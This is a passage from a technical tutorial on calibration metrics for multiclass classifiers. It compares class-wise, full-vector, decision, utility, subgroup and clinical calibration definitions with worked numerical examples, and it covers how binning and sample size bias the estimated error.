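Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients the same prediction: 80% bronchitis, 15% asthma and 5% a rare disease. In fact 800 have bronchitis, 80 have asthma and 120 have the rare disease. The top answer is right 80% of the time, so the confidence ECE and the top-label ECE are both zero.

Suppose that missing the disease does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary test. It is then best to test anyone whose risk exceeds 1/(1+9), or 10%. Patients with a predicted risk of 5% don't get the test, although their true risk is 12%. The class-wise check shows gaps of seven percentage points for asthma and for the rare disease, and the class-wise ECE is 0.047.

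Something similar happens with real data. In their supplementary material, Kull and colleagues plot reliability diagrams for a small neural network on a data set with three classes. The confidence diagram has only small gaps, but the diagrams for each class show that the probabilities for class 1 are too low, while those for classes 2 and 3 are too high between 0.2 and 0.5 and too low above that. Nixon and colleagues also found that the calibration error of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 varied considerably from class to class.

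### Averages, worst classes and weights

An average can hide one bad class among many good ones. There are several other ways to summarise the same bins, and for the 30 cases they give very different numbers:

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Average of the class errors (class-wise ECE) | 0.179 |
| Contraharmonic mean of the class errors | 0.182 |
| Error of the worst class (class 3) | 0.202 |
| Marginal calibration error, equal weights | 0.220 |
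| Average of each class's largest gap | 0.340 |
| Largest gap in any class | 0.486 |

The contraharmonic mean, which Lane describes, is the sum of the squared class errors divided by the sum of the class errors. It gives more weight to badly calibrated classes but still includes the rest.

The worst class's error is easier to explain, and it suits a user who needs every class to meet some standard. But the maximum of many noisy estimates is biased upwards, so with 100 classes the largest error may be due to chance. It helps to name the class and give its number of cases.

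Another option is to weight the classes. Weighting by frequency makes the result describe a typical case, but a disease that affects 1% of patients then gets a weight of only 0.01. Kumar and colleagues let the weights reflect each class's importance. If errors about class 3 mattered eight times as much as errors about either of the others, the weights would be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the weighted average for the 30 cases would be 0.195. No choice of weights is neutral, since even equal weights assume that errors about every class matter equally. Evaluators should therefore choose the weights before they see the results.

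All of these schemes handle rare classes poorly because the errors on those classes are small in absolute terms. Suppose a disease affects 100 of 10,000 patients and the model gives everyone a 0.1% chance of having it. The class error for the disease is 0.009. A common condition whose predicted probability is always two percentage points too high has an error of 0.02, so it looks more than twice as bad, although the model understates the risk of the rare disease tenfold. Nixon and colleagues remark that the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 can matter far more than the difference between 0.3 and 0.301.

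A ratio shows this better than a difference. Lane lists the expected number of events divided by the observed number, which is 10/100, or 0.1, for the rare disease. The ratio doesn't show how the errors vary along the scale, but a rare class may have too few events to study that anyway.

### Why the average shrinks with many classes

The highest possible class-wise ECE falls as the number of classes grows. For a single case, each class has an absolute difference between its predicted probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. If the true class got probability p, its difference is 1 − p. The other classes share the remaining probability, so their differences also add up to 1 − p. The total over all classes is therefore 2(1 − p), which is at most 2.

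Binning can cancel errors but can't increase their total, so the class ECEs also add up to at most 2, and their average over K classes is at most 2/K. This maximum is 0.2 for ten classes, 0.02 for 100 and 0.002 for 1,000. A model reaches it if it always gives probability 1 to a wrong class.

This can be misleading even for a less extreme model. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes, and the model predicts each of them equally often. Its confidence is always 0.9, but it is right only 60% of the time, and it spreads the remaining 0.1 of probability evenly over the other classes. Its confidence ECE is 0.3, which is terrible. For any one class, the overconfident predictions make up a thousandth of the cases, so they add 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003 to the class error. In the other cases, the class's predicted probability is too low by about 0.0003, which adds about another 0.0003. The class-wise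 ECE is therefore about 0.0006.

The easiest remedy is to report the sum of the class errors instead of their average. Here the sum is 0.6, twice the confidence ECE. It always lies between 0 and 2, whatever the number of classes, but like the average it does not show which classes are miscalibrated.

### How recalibration methods compared in 2019

Kull and colleagues set out to compare their own recalibration method, Dirichlet calibration, with existing ones, and their measures included both confidence ECE and class-wise ECE. They tried eight recalibration methods on 21 mostly small data sets with 11 kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to decision trees. Two combinations ran too long, which left 229. For each one they ranked the eight methods and the option of no recalibration from 1 (best) to 9. These are some of the average ranks:

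| Method | Rank by confidence ECE | Rank by class-wise ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet calibration | 3.20 | 3.28 |
| Vector scaling | 3.50 | 3.34 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.59 | 3.54 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.12 | 5.89 |
| No recalibration | 6.27 | 6.12 |
| Histogram binning, equal-width bins | 6.75 | 6.67 |
| Histogram binning, equal-size bins | 8.12 | 7.99 |

Vector scaling has a multiplier and an offset for each class, while temperature scaling has one number for all classes. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function to each class separately. Dirichlet calibration computes each class's new score from the logarithms of all the old probabilities. It has two versions, and the table shows the one that did better on these two measures.

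The methods rank in the same order in both columns, so for most of them the choice of measure mattered little. It mattered more for temperature scaling, which had a worse average rank than no recalibration for two of the 11 kinds of classifier by confidence ECE, but for six by class-wise ECE. For a boosted classifier on a data set about cars, for example, temperature scaling left the confidence ECE almost unchanged (0.146 before, 0.147 after) but raised the class-wise ECE from 0.296 to 0.327.

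The team also tested neural networks that classify images. For four of them the class-wise figures were:

| Network and data set | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 0.198 | 0.171 | 0.057 | 0.059 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | 0.473 | 0.385 | 0.203 | 0.213 |
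| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.420 | 0.186 | 0.171 | 0.180 |

These values must be sums over the classes, although the formula in the paper divides by K. An average over 100 classes could be at most 0.02, and the table has 0.473. Comparing the values with averages from another paper therefore requires dividing them by 100 for CIFAR-100 and, presumably, by 10 for CIFAR-10. The paper's discussion of the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet also gives 0.186 and 0.180, which are the values for CIFAR-100.

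Temperature scaling cut the Wide ResNet's confidence ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.045 to 0.008 and halved its class-wise ECE. But the probabilities for class 2 were still off in the same direction in every bin, and those for class 4 in the opposite direction. A single temperature cannot correct both biases. Dirichlet calibration reduced the error for class 2 from 0.010 to 0.003.

### Leaving out tiny probabilities, and bins of equal size

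With many classes, nearly all of a model's predicted probabilities are close to zero. Nixon and colleagues warn that these tiny predictions can "wash out" the calibration score, and they tried two changes to the static calibration error.

Their adaptive calibration error divides each class's predictions into bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, so the bins are narrow where there are many predictions. Adaptive bins also gave more stable rankings of recalibration methods. When they varied the number of bins from 10 to 50, the rankings had an average correlation with each other of 0.59 using adaptive bins and 0.37 using equal-width bins.

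Adaptive bins do not remove the dilution, since the ceiling of 2/K holds for any bins. They can also become too wide where predictions are sparse, as Nixon and colleagues acknowledge. With 25,000 test images, 1,000 equally common classes and 15 bins, each bin holds about 1,667 images, but each class has only 25. If the model is reasonably good, most of those 25 will be in the top bin with more than 1,600 images of other classes. That bin may run from 0.001 to 1, so errors at 0.9 and at 0.01 can cancel within it.

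The thresholded version leaves out all probabilities below a cut-off such as 0.01. This removes most of the near-zero predictions but keeps the serious second and third choices that confidence ECE ignores. However, it cannot detect a class whose probability is always far too low. For example, it would leave out every prediction for the disease that affected 1% of patients but always got a probability of 0.1%. Thresholding also gives more weight to classes that the model predicts with high confidence.

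The choice can change which recalibration method looks best. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight methods on a single network for CIFAR-10 by 32 measures, including these four:

| Method | Confidence ECE | Static | Adaptive | Adaptive with a threshold of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1st | 4th | 3rd | 7th |
| Histogram binning for each class | 6th | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Isotonic regression | 5th | 8th | 8th | 3rd |
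| Vector scaling | 8th | 7th | 7th | 8th |

Isotonic regression rises from last place to third once probabilities below 0.01 are excluded. A result from one network can't establish which method is best, but it shows that a threshold can change how methods rank. According to Lane, the inventors of these measures recommend the adaptive version in general and the thresholded version when there are more than 100 classes. Anyone using the thresholded version should state the threshold and check important rare classes separately.

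### Passing for every class but failing on confidence

Lane calls class-wise calibration more restrictive than confidence calibration, because overestimates for one class cannot cancel underestimates for another. But a model can be calibrated for every class and still have the wrong confidence. Silva Filho and colleagues construct an example from four groups of ten cases:

| Predicted probabilities | Cases of class 1 | Cases of class 2 | Cases of class 3 | Top answer right |
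|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 of 10 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 of 10 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 of 10 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2 | 7 | 1 | 7 of 10 |

Every class passes the class-wise check. Class 1 has a predicted probability of 0.3 in the first and last groups, where it makes up 6 of 20 cases, and 0.4 in the middle two, where it makes up 8 of 20. Class 2 has a predicted probability of 0.3 in the first two groups (6 of 20) and 0.6 in the last two (12 of 20). Class 3 has a different predicted probability in each group, and its frequency matches that probability in all of them.

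The confidence is 0.6 in the last two groups, which matches the 12 of 20 answers that are right. In the first two groups the confidence is 0.4, but only 7 of the 20 answers, or 35%, are right. The confidence ECE is therefore 0.025.

The two checks give different results for class 1 at probability 0.4. The class-wise check pools the second group, where 30% of cases belong to class 1, with the third, where 50% do, and the average is exactly 40%. The confidence check uses only the 30% from the second group, because the model ranks class 2 first in the third group.

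Silva Filho and colleagues describe such cases as rare, and the error here is small. Failures in the other direction are easier to produce, as in the example of the patients with the rare disease. A user who relies on both the top answer and the other probabilities should still compute both measures. Good results on both don't guarantee full-vector calibration, the most demanding definition. It fails in this example because none of the four groups has class frequencies that match its whole list of probabilities.

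## Stronger definitions and how to choose among them

Confidence, top-label and class-wise calibration each look at one probability at a time. Full-vector calibration looks at the whole list. A model f has it if, for every vector q = (q₁, …, q_K) that it gives out and every class k,

P(Y = k | f(X) = q) = qₖ.

Under full-vector calibration, of all the cases that received the prediction (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), 20% must belong to class 1, 30% to class 2 and 50% to class 3. A model that meets this requirement also passes the three weaker checks, because they pool cases with different vectors, and pooling groups that all match their predictions cannot create a mismatch. Passing all three does not guarantee full-vector calibration. Kazantsev, Moulines and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* that confidence calibration and class-wise calibration are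 necessary but not sufficient for it.

### Six predictions that pass every simpler check

Suppose a model gives only six predictions, the six orderings of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and gives each of them equally often.

| Prediction | True frequencies | True minus predicted |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | (+0.1, −0.1, 0) |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | (+0.1, −0.1, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (+0.1, −0.1, 0) |
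| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (−0.1, +0.1, 0) |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | (−0.1, +0.1, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | (−0.1, +0.1, 0) |

Every prediction is wrong about classes 1 and 2. But each class receives each probability in exactly two of the six predictions, and the two errors cancel:

| Probability given to the class | Class 1: true frequencies | Class 2: true frequencies | Class 3: true frequencies |
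|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Each pair averages to the probability on its left, so the model has class-wise calibration. The bottom row shows that the model also passes the other two checks, because its confidence is always 0.5 and its top answer is right half the time, whichever class it is.

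Suppose someone offers an even-money bet on class 1 against class 2, with the stake returned if class 3 occurs. When the prediction is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), a €1 bet on class 2 should gain 0.3 − 0.2, or €0.10, on average. In fact class 1 is more common than class 2 after this prediction, so the bet loses €0.10 on average. A gambler who always backs whichever of the two classes has the higher predicted probability expects to gain an average of €0.20 per bet over the six predictions, but gains only €0.13.

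### Why hardly anyone checks the whole vector

Full-vector calibration is hard to check by grouping cases with the same predicted vector, because there are too many different vectors. The 30 cases contain 25 different vectors, and 20 of those occur only once. Rounding helps little when there are many classes. If a model rounds every probability to a multiple of 0.1, it has 66 possible predictions for three classes, 92,378 for ten and about 43 trillion for 100.

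Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) prove in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* a lower bound on the number of cases needed to test full-vector calibration. With k classes, any test that usually accepts models with full-vector calibration and usually rejects models at least a distance α from it needs at least (c/α)^((k−1)/2) cases, where c is a constant. For small α, this minimum grows exponentially with the number of classes.

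The proof compares two worlds in which the model gives a huge number of clearly different predictions, all equally often. In the first, the true class is drawn afresh for each case with the predicted probabilities, so the model is perfectly calibrated. In the second, the class is drawn only once for each distinct prediction and reused whenever that prediction recurs. A prediction of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) might then always come with class 2, which is very bad calibration. Data from the two worlds are statistically indistinguishable until some prediction comes up twice.

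In the birthday paradox, 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday, and the number needed grows with the square root of the number of possible days. By the same rule, if there are 43 trillion possible predictions, all equally common, nearly eight million cases are needed for an even chance that two have the same prediction.

This theorem covers the worst case. It rules out a general test that can confirm full-vector calibration for a model with many classes from a sample of realistic size. A model that gives only a few different vectors is still easy to check, and any failed class-wise or confidence check is enough to show that a model lacks full-vector calibration. Smoothing over neighbouring vectors instead of binning them does not help much. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *h-calibration* that the bias of such estimates grows with the number of classes,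 and that only an exponentially larger sample can offset it.

Adding up the errors differently makes the problem easier. In *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓ_p Error*, Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025) bin whole vectors and multiply the gap for each bin and class by the bin's share of the cases. An ECE is the sum of these products, but they raise each product to a power p before adding, then take the p-th root of the sum. For every p above 1, the number of cases needed to bring a given model's error down to ε does not grow exponentially with the number of classes. As ε shrinks, this number grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ for p = 2 and as 1/ε²² for p = 1.1. They have no such result for p = 1, which is the ECE.

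This works because higher powers give small bins less weight. When p is infinite, the error is the largest product of a bin's share of the cases and its calibration gap, so a bin with 1% of the cases can't contribute more than 0.01. But if a model spreads its cases evenly over 1,000 bins, the error can't exceed 0.001 even if every prediction is badly wrong. A low value is therefore weak evidence of good calibration when a model rarely gives the same prediction twice.

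### Weighted calibration

Gopalan and colleagues compare definitions with a general frame from earlier work, weighted calibration. Let v be the predicted vector and let y be the outcome written as a vector, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. An auditor chooses a weight between −1 and 1 for each class, and the weights may depend on the prediction. The weighted calibration error is the largest value of

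| average of Σₖ wₖ(v) × (yₖ − vₖ) |

that any permitted choice of weights can produce. If the model has full-vector calibration, the average is zero for all weights. Weaker definitions permit fewer weights:

| Definition | Weights the auditor may use |
|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | on the top class only, depending on the confidence |
| Top-label calibration | on the top class only, depending on the confidence and on which class it is |
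| Class-wise calibration | on one class only, depending on that class's probability |
| Full-vector calibration | on all classes, depending in any way on the whole vector |

In the six-orderings example, an auditor can give class 1 a weight of 1 and class 2 a weight of −1 for the first three predictions, and swap the signs for the other three. This gives an error of 0.2. None of the weaker definitions allows these weights, because the weights depend on the order of all three probabilities.

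The frame suggests looking for a family of weights that is rich enough to be useful but small enough to check. Gopalan and colleagues start from a question that users often ask, which is whether the true class belongs to some set. A user of an image classifier may want to know if a picture shows an animal, and will naturally add up the probabilities of "cat" and "dog". Class-wise calibration does not make that sum reliable. Suppose a model gives four predictions equally often:

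| Prediction (cat, dog, car, lorry) | True frequencies | Predicted "animal" | True "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Each of the four classes is calibrated on its own. When the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.2, for example, the true frequency is either 0.3 or 0.1, which averages to 0.2. Yet the probability of "animal" is always off by 0.2. This can only happen with four or more classes, because with three, "class 1 or class 2" is the same as "not class 3", which the class-wise check covers.

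Checking every set of classes with a sharp cut-off, such as "the total probability of the set is above 0.5", is too slow. Gopalan and colleagues show that it is as hard as a learning problem for which researchers believe no fast algorithm exists. Their compromise, projected smooth calibration, uses weights that each depend on the prediction only through one weighted sum of the probabilities and change gradually with that sum. If the resulting error is small, the predicted total for every set of classes is close to a perfectly calibrated prediction for that set.

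The number of cases and the computing time both grow as k, the number of classes, raised to a power proportional to 1/α, where α is the error to detect. This is polynomial in k for a fixed α, but halving α squares the bound. The guarantee applies to each set of classes separately. One well-calibrated prediction may be near the model's total for "animal" and another near its total for "vehicle", even if no single calibrated model gives both.

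### Decision calibration

A user with a known decision to make needs less than this. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, start from the idea that errors in the probabilities matter only if they affect decisions or their expected loss. Their user has a list of actions and a loss for every combination of action and true class, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss according to the model. Decision calibration requires the average loss computed from the predictions to equal the average loss the user incurs. This equality must hold for every loss function in a chosen family, even when the user follows the decision rule for a different loss function in that family.

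This guarantees that users know in advance the average loss from their decisions, and that they cannot reduce it by switching to a decision rule designed for another loss in the family.

The 30 cases show how both can fail. Suppose the classes are the states of a machine. A sound machine (class 1) costs nothing. A minor fault (class 2) costs €100 and a major fault (class 3) costs €300, unless the owner pays €80 for a service that prevents either loss. The owner should order the service whenever the expected loss without it, 100 × p₂ + 300 × p₃, exceeds 80.

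| Action | Cases | Predicted number in classes 1, 2, 3 | Actual number | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 9 | 7.2, 1.1, 0.7 | 5, 1, 3 | €320 | €1,000 |
| Service | 21 | 5.4, 6.3, 9.4 | 5, 9, 7 | €1,680 | €1,680 |
| Total | 30 | 12.6, 7.4, 10.1 | 10, 10, 10 | €2,000 | €2,680 |

The owner expects to pay €2,000 but pays €2,680. Servicing every machine would have cost €2,400, so the owner would have done better to ignore the model. The extra cost comes from three major faults among the nine machines that the owner left alone. If the predicted probabilities were right, three or more major faults would occur among those nine only about 2% of the time.

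This table also gives a procedure for checking predictions. For a decision with K actions, one sorts the cases into K groups by the action that the predictions recommend, then compares predicted with actual class frequencies in each group. A choice among three treatments needs only three groups, even if there are a thousand possible diseases. This is why Zhao and colleagues can prove that the check needs only a number of cases polynomial in the number of classes and actions, even when it covers all loss functions with K actions at once.

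They also show which decisions the older definitions serve:

- Confidence calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for users who either name a class or abstain at a fixed cost, when all wrong answers are equally bad.
- Class-wise calibration is equivalent to it for decisions about one class at a time, with separate costs for the two kinds of mistake and an option to abstain.
- Full-vector calibration is equivalent to it for all decisions whatsoever.

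In the main experiment, a network classified photographs of skin lesions into seven categories with about 90% accuracy, and a hypothetical hospital decided whether to treat. Leaving a malignant lesion untreated had a high loss, and treating a benign one had a moderate loss. Over repeated splits of the data, the true loss was generally much greater than the loss the predictions implied. After recalibration for decisions, the two almost matched. The method still helped on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, but it helped less and was more prone to overfitting.

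A modest sample is enough to check every two-action decision, but Gopalan and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that no fast algorithm can always find the decision for which the model does worst. Zhao and colleagues use an approximate search, which is not guaranteed to find it.

### Checking expected costs directly

*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) avoids part of this difficulty. The user assigns a value, or utility, to each outcome, and the model's probabilities then imply an expected utility for each case. Utility calibration compares expected with realised utility over every possible range of expected utility, so no one has to choose bins. It reports the largest total discrepancy in any range, divided by the total number of cases.

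In the machine example, we compare the expected and actual costs of leaving a machine alone. The worst range covers expected costs from €20 to €120. It holds 12 machines, with a total expected cost of €850 and a total actual cost of €1,900. Dividing the difference by all 30 cases gives a utility calibration error of €35 per machine.

For one known set of costs, the sample needed for a given precision does not depend on the number of classes. The sample must grow roughly in proportion to the number of classes to cover every possible set of costs at once, or every scheme that rewards a model for ranking the true class highly. Finding the worst set of costs is again too slow, so Hegazy and colleagues draw 1,500 sets at random and plot the distribution of the errors.

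They compared recalibration methods on a network that classifies ImageNet images into 1,000 classes. The last column shows the largest utility calibration error across questions about whether an image belongs to a given class and whether its true class is among the top K.

| Method | Brier score | Class-wise ECE | Confidence ECE | Utility calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.225 | 0.000247 | 0.0945 | 0.124 |
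| Temperature scaling | 0.216 | 0.000150 | 0.0212 | 0.045 |
| Vector scaling | 0.227 | 0.000155 | 0.0346 | 0.037 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.228 | 0.000112 | 0.0317 | 0.054 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.213 | 0.000135 | 0.0138 | 0.026 |
| Patching | 0.216 | 0.000156 | 0.0111 | 0.022 |

Patching does best in the last column, as expected, because it repeatedly finds the range with the largest utility error and corrects it. But it has the worst class-wise ECE of the five methods, while isotonic regression has the best class-wise ECE and the worst Brier score. Vector scaling does best of all on random ranking rewards and worst of the five on random costs. *What is Your Metric Telling You?* reports a similar pattern for other networks, where many common recalibration methods do not improve all the use-specific versions of ECE.

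Some users want a shortlist instead of a single answer. A doctor might rule out unlikely diagnoses while keeping the total probability of the rest at or above 80%. Kazantsev and colleagues define cumulative mass calibration for this purpose. It requires such lists to contain the true class at least 80% of the time, and the same must hold for every other target probability. For the 30 cases, the 80% lists contain the true class only 19 or 20 times (63% or 67%), depending on how one breaks a tie.

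### Calibration within subgroups

All the definitions so far average over everyone who gets the same prediction. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for 1,000 patients and 100 of them have the event, so the prediction is calibrated. If half the patients are men with a true risk of 15% and half are women with a true risk of 5%, the prediction is too low for the men and too high for the women. A rule to treat everyone with a predicted risk above 12% would leave all the men untreated.

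Subgroup calibration, or multicalibration, requires the predictions to be calibrated within every group g on a chosen list:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s, X in g) = s.

The groups may overlap, as with men, smokers and people over 60. To measure the error, one computes the binary ECE within each group, multiplies it by the group's share of the cases and reports the largest result. This weighting makes errors in small groups look small, so each group's unweighted ECE is worth reporting too.

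*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) calculates how much data is needed to produce predictions with a subgroup error of at most ε. Plain calibration needs about 1/ε² cases, because predicting the overall event rate for everyone is enough to achieve it. Subgroup calibration needs about 1/ε³ if the list of groups may grow as ε shrinks, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. With a fixed list, the number of cases is again proportional to 1/ε², but the constant can be large. Ten overlapping groups can divide people into as many as 1,024 combinations, and the simplest method estimates an event rate for each.

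Hospitals already run such checks. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes one that groups patients by race, gender, hospital and type of insurance. It corrects for the number of comparisons because, with enough groups, some will look miscalibrated by chance.

### The medical ladder

Medical statisticians developed their own definitions, mostly for yes/no events. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) arranged them in four levels. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* notes that each level implies the ones below it.

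| Level | Requirement | Closest machine-learning term |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the overall event rate. | Comparing a class's average probability with its frequency |
| Weak | In addition, the risks are on the whole neither too extreme nor too moderate. | No common term |
| Moderate | Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10% have the event, and so on for every risk. | The yes/no definition, which class-wise calibration applies to each class |
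| Strong | The predicted risk equals the event rate for every combination of predictor values. | None; stricter than full-vector calibration |

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) explains how to assess each level. The mean level requires only two numbers. The weak level uses an intercept, which should be 0, and a slope, which should be 1, from a regression on the log-odds. A slope below 1 means high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low. One model for blocked coronary arteries had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The moderate level requires a smooth calibration curve, for which an earlier proposal sets a minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. With fewer patients, Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to stop at the weak level.

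"Strong" calibration means different things in machine learning and medicine. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (Mortier, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) uses "calibration in the strong sense" for full-vector calibration, as do several other machine-learning papers. With only two classes, full-vector calibration is the same as the yes/no definition, which medicine calls moderate. Medicine's strong level requires predictions to match the true risk among patients who share all their predictor values, such as age, sex and blood pressure, not just among patients who share a prediction. If a model gives a risk of 10% both to young smokers with a true risk of 14% and to an equal number of older non-smokers with a true risk of 6%, it can pass the moderate level but not the strong one.

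Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration utopian and argue that pursuing it is counterproductive because it encourages needlessly complex models. They recommend moderate calibration instead, and prove that it cannot lead to harmful decisions. Suppose treatment does more good than harm only for patients with a risk above 20%, and a doctor treats exactly those patients whose predicted risk is above 20%. Under moderate calibration, more than 20% of the treated patients would have had the event, so treating them was right on average. At most 20% of the others would have had it, so not treating them was also right on average. The doctor therefore does at least as well on average as by treating everyone or no one.

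*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* adds two limits to this guarantee. The guarantee holds only for the patients as a whole, so using the model can still do harm within a subgroup. And nobody can confirm moderate calibration exactly from data, because many models give almost every patient a different risk.

Miscalibration can outweigh a small advantage in ranking patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of two heart disease risk models, NICE Framingham and QRISK2-2011, on two million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients only slightly better, and it overestimated their risks, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham would have selected 206.

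### What none of them guarantees

No definition of calibration guarantees the right probability for an individual case. Kazantsev and colleagues point out that a model can have full-vector calibration and still give individual cases probabilities far from the true ones. For instance, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's constant score of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated even though it is wrong for every individual.

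Subgroup calibration narrows the gap between a group's risk and an individual's by making the groups smaller, and medicine's strong calibration narrows it further. But two patients with identical hospital records may still differ in ways that nobody measured. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold for the hospital, which treats many patients, but not for each patient. A doctor can honestly say that of 100 people with a given score, about ten have a heart attack within ten years, but no calibration check can establish that one patient's own risk is exactly 10%.

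### Matching the definition to the use

Stronger definitions need more data and often more computing time, so it makes sense to choose the weakest one that covers the decision at hand. If several groups of people will depend on the predictions, evaluators should also run the same check within each group that is large enough.

| Use | Definition to check | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining when unsure | Confidence calibration | If some wrong answers do more harm than others, use top-label calibration or put the harms into a decision check. |
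| Acting on a rare class | The yes/no definition for that class, which is one part of class-wise calibration | Look closely at probabilities near the threshold for action. An average over all classes can hide the error. |
| Weighing several outcomes by cost | Decision calibration or utility calibration with those costs | If the costs are uncertain, repeat the check with several plausible sets. |
| Quoting a risk to a patient | Moderate calibration in patients from the same setting, and within relevant subgroups | Describe the risk as a frequency among similar patients. |

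## Choosing bins and sample size so that the error estimate can be trusted

Each definition of calibration describes frequencies over an unlimited run of cases, but an evaluator has only a finite test set. A binned ECE computed from that set can be too low because wide bins hide gaps, or too high because bins with few cases show gaps due to chance. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that an estimate of the true error has to account for both.

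### Gaps that cancel within a bin

Suppose first that the test set is unlimited, so there is no sampling error. Let g(s) be the true gap at score s, meaning the frequency of the event among cases with that score, minus s. The true ECE is the average of |g| over all cases. The binned ECE instead averages g within each bin and then takes the absolute value. Positive and negative gaps can cancel in that average, so its absolute value is never larger than the average of |g| in the same bin. The binned ECE therefore can't exceed the true ECE. Kumar and colleagues prove the same for squared gaps and higher powers.

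They also show how large the difference can be. In their example, a model's scores all lie between 0.49 and 0.51, and in each bin the event always happens for roughly the lower half of the scores and never for the rest. The frequency in every bin then matches the mean prediction, so the binned error is zero, although every score is wrong by at least 0.49. A case like this exists for any fixed set of bins, however narrow.

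Real models are less extreme, but their measured error can also rise with the number of bins. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an ImageNet network with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores, and measured the error (the root of the average squared gap) on 25,000 images. It was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins. Some of this increase may be noise, since using more bins leaves fewer images in each.

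### Gaps that chance creates

Now take a perfectly calibrated model and a limited test set. If a bin has m cases and the event has probability p in each, the observed frequency varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). It is approximately normal, and a normal variable lies on average √(2/π), or 0.798, standard deviations from its mean. (With φ for the standard normal density, the average of |z| is twice the integral of zφ(z) from zero upwards, which is 2φ(0) = √(2/π).)

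Suppose the true ECE is zero and there are ten groups of equal size, with predicted rates of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The average of √(p(1 − p)) over these rates is 0.397. With 1,000 cases, each group has 100, so the expected value of the estimated ECE is 0.798 × 0.397/√100, or about 0.032.

The same calculation for other numbers of cases and bins gives the score that a perfectly calibrated model gets on average, its noise floor:

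| Cases | 10 bins | 15 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

The floor is roughly 0.32 × √(B/N) for B bins and N cases. A study therefore needs about B/(10t²) cases to bring the floor down to t. With ten bins, a floor of 0.01 requires about 10,000 cases, and halving the floor requires four times as many. Both formulas assume that predictions are spread evenly over the scale. If they are all near 0.99, the factor of 0.32 falls to about 0.08.

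For the 30 cases, the binary ECE for class 1 was 0.188 with five equal-width bins. A perfectly calibrated model that gave the same predictions would score 0.120 on average. So although 0.188 looks very poor, it is not far above what chance produces in a sample this small.

It would be wrong to subtract 0.120 from 0.188, because chance adds less to a real gap than to no gap at all. Take a bin of 100 cases in which the event's true rate is 50%:

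| Prediction | True gap | Average measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.150 |

Chance errors average out when the true gap is large, because they make the measured gap too small about as often as too large. But when the true gap is zero, any deviation makes the measured gap too large. The bias is therefore worst for the best-calibrated models, which makes it hard to tell a good model from an excellent one.

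### Equal-width or equal-size bins

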